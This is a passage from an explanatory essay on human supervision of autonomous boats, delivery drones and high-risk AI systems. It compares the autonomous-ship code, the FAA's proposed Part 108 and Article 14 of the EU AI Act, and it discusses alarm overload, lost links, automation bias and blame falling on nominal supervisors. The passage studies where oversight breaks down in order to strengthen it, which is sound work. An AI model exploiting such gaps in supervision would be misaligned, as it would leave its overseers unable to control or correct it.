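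The rules on alarms suit a centre with several people on duty. A display that covers several ships should sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. Each alert should explain the consequences well enough that the operator can decide what to do. Designers should keep the number of alerts low, with no more than one per situation if practicable. The lone officer would benefit from clear alerts but has no colleague to pass them to.

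In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until it is over. If the officer were master of both boat four and boat twelve, she would have to take control of two vessels at once. The code allows each ship only one master at a time but doesn't limit how many ships one master may have. The governments that approve the watchkeeping plan would have to notice the problem.

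Under another part of the code, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software without risk to the task. One person cannot be prepared to take over 20 ships at once, so a government that read this sentence literally would have to reject most plans for large fleets with small staffs.

#### Lost links, handovers and records

A ship that can no longer stay within its approved operating limits must enter a "fallback state", which its designers have defined and assessed in advance. It might hold its position, for instance, or sail slowly to an anchorage. Losing the link can trigger the fallback state. This state must not create an intolerable risk to others, and a ship may need more than one. Stopping isn't always safe, as the Californian robot-boat collision shows.

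The ship should notify its operators when it enters a fallback state, but boat seven can't do that without a link. The code partly covers this by requiring the control station to show the state of the connection. The officer would know that she had lost the link to boat seven and how the boat was supposed to respond, but not whether it was doing so.

The provisions on handovers address the confusion aboard the *McCain*. Two places must not be able to control a ship at the same time, and both the centre and the ship must clearly show which one has control.

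Ships must keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what happened, including remote commands and the software's decisions. From this record, investigators could see which alarm the officer opened first and how long the other went unopened.

### Delivery drones and the operating company

In the United States, a certified remote pilot is normally responsible for each flight of a small commercial drone. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule, called Part 108, that would give the operating company the main responsibility for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. The company would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators to monitor the drones and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

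The proposal would limit a delivery company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, to 100 active drones. It sets no general limit on the number of drones per coordinator, so a company with 100 drones might employ ten coordinators on a shift or only one, as in the Wing simulator study.

The final rule may differ. The FAA sent it to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, but Harrison (2026) notes in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its substance was not public. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the rule is still under review and that the FAA has until 7 December to issue it. The Transportation Department's chief of staff, Pete Meachum, told an industry meeting that what was already public was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. His remark suggests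 that little will change, but it doesn't settle the number of drones per coordinator.

Meachum attributed part of the delay to concern about locking the rules into one technology. In January the FAA asked for more comments on right of way and on the devices aircraft use to broadcast their positions. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. AVweb also mentions a later GAO report that found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones will communicate and avoid each other.

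Suppose a coordinator is overseeing 20 drones when an alarm from drone four alerts her to a light aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position. The drone may have the right of way, but the aircraft's pilot may not see it, so she still has to act. Meanwhile, drone twelve's battery warning has to wait, and drone seven, which has lost its link, can only follow the plan it carried at take-off. If one of the drones crashes, the company is responsible for having assigned her 20 of them, and an investigation would naturally start with that decision rather than the order in which she opened the two alerts.

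### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

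Being aware of the bias may do little to prevent it. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, people were better at rejecting bad advice when they had a reason they could check. A maker could satisfy a weak reading of Article 14 with a warning in the manual, but a stronger reading would require testing whether operators catch the system's errors at the workload they will face.

Other articles of the Act require organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system must log events automatically, and the organisations must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not specify how many machines one person may supervise.

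Article 14 also leaves out most of the relevant vehicles. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A navy's patrol boat would therefore be exempt, although the same model might not be if a coastguard used it for civilian work. Cars, civil aircraft and marine equipment come under separate EU product laws, and legislators are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those laws. Article 14 applies more directly to, for example, 20 robots that adjust valves for a city's gas supply, if their software is a safety component of the network.

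If one of those robots lost its link, its supervisor could not use a stop button that depended on the link, so the makers would need to have designed the robot to reach a safe state by itself. If two other robots raised alarms at the same time, she would have the legal power to halt both but might not have time to find out whether that was safe, and closing a gas valve can also cause harm.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as gas supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

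| Question | Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous-ship code | Part 108 as proposed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Commanders and operators | The master | Mainly the operating company | The maker and the organisation using the system |
| How many vehicles per person? | No number | No number; governments approve a plan | No general number; some limits per company | No number |
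| What must the machine show? | Its status | The consequences of alerts, the state of the link, who has control | Final text not public | Output that people can interpret |
| When must it stop or ask? | When it can't stay within the intended limits | When it leaves its operating limits | Final text not public | When a person halts it |
| What must it record? | Technology open to audit | At least 30 days of data, including automated decisions | Record-keeping duties expected | Event logs, kept at least six months |

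### Whether a nominal supervisor only absorbs blame

None of these rules limits how many boats one officer may oversee, so an officer can be formally in charge of boats she has no realistic chance of controlling. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may likewise absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

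The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had been streaming a show while the car drove, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had made the decisions about staffing and monitoring, and only the operator was criminally charged.

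The officer with 20 boats has done much less wrong. If boat twelve floods and sinks while she is turning boat four away from the ferry, an investigator could accurately write that she left a flooding alarm unanswered for three minutes. A reader who didn't know about the ferry would think she was negligent.

How often two alarms will overlap is also predictable. If each boat raises an alarm once every ten hours on average, at random times, 20 boats raise two an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour watch. The chance that another alarm arrives during the three minutes she spends on one is about 10%, so she should expect about three overlaps in every two watches. With six boats, she should expect about one in every seven watches. Whoever assigned her 20 boats could have done this calculation, and she could not have changed the result by being more careful.

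Defenders of autonomous systems reply that people are still responsible, including others besides the person at the screen. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a "responsibility gap" because people make decisions before any system goes into use. Engineers decide what a boat does when its link fails, a commander sets its area and limits, and someone decides how many boats each officer oversees. The officer would answer only for what she did with the time and information she had.

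This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the right people answer for their decisions. In a large organisation, the engineer can blame the commander, the commander can blame the staffing plan, and the planner can blame the budget. The ship code helps prevent this by requiring a company to submit its watchkeeping plan for approval and keep records that can show the plan was wrong. At the rate in the example, 30 days of logs from a centre with 20 boats would contain nearly 140 overlapping alarms, so a company with those logs could hardly call the accident unforeseeable.

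Deciding in advance also works better for some tasks than for others. A commander can decide at noon how far a boat should keep from ferries that night, but she cannot know then whether an attack at 02:40 would kill civilians, because a fishing boat may enter the area after the link has failed. The laws of war require attackers to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If nobody can see the target or reach the boat, the commander's only reliable way to meet that duty may be to forbid the attack once the link is lost.

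Even if responsibility moves upwards, the officer could still be at fault for ignoring both alarms, or for accepting boats she knew she couldn't handle. Blaming her for accepting them is fair only if she was free to refuse. The AI Act's requirement that supervisors have "authority" comes closest to requiring that freedom. A navy could make it concrete by letting a watch officer send boats home, or order them to stop, whenever she judges that she has too many.
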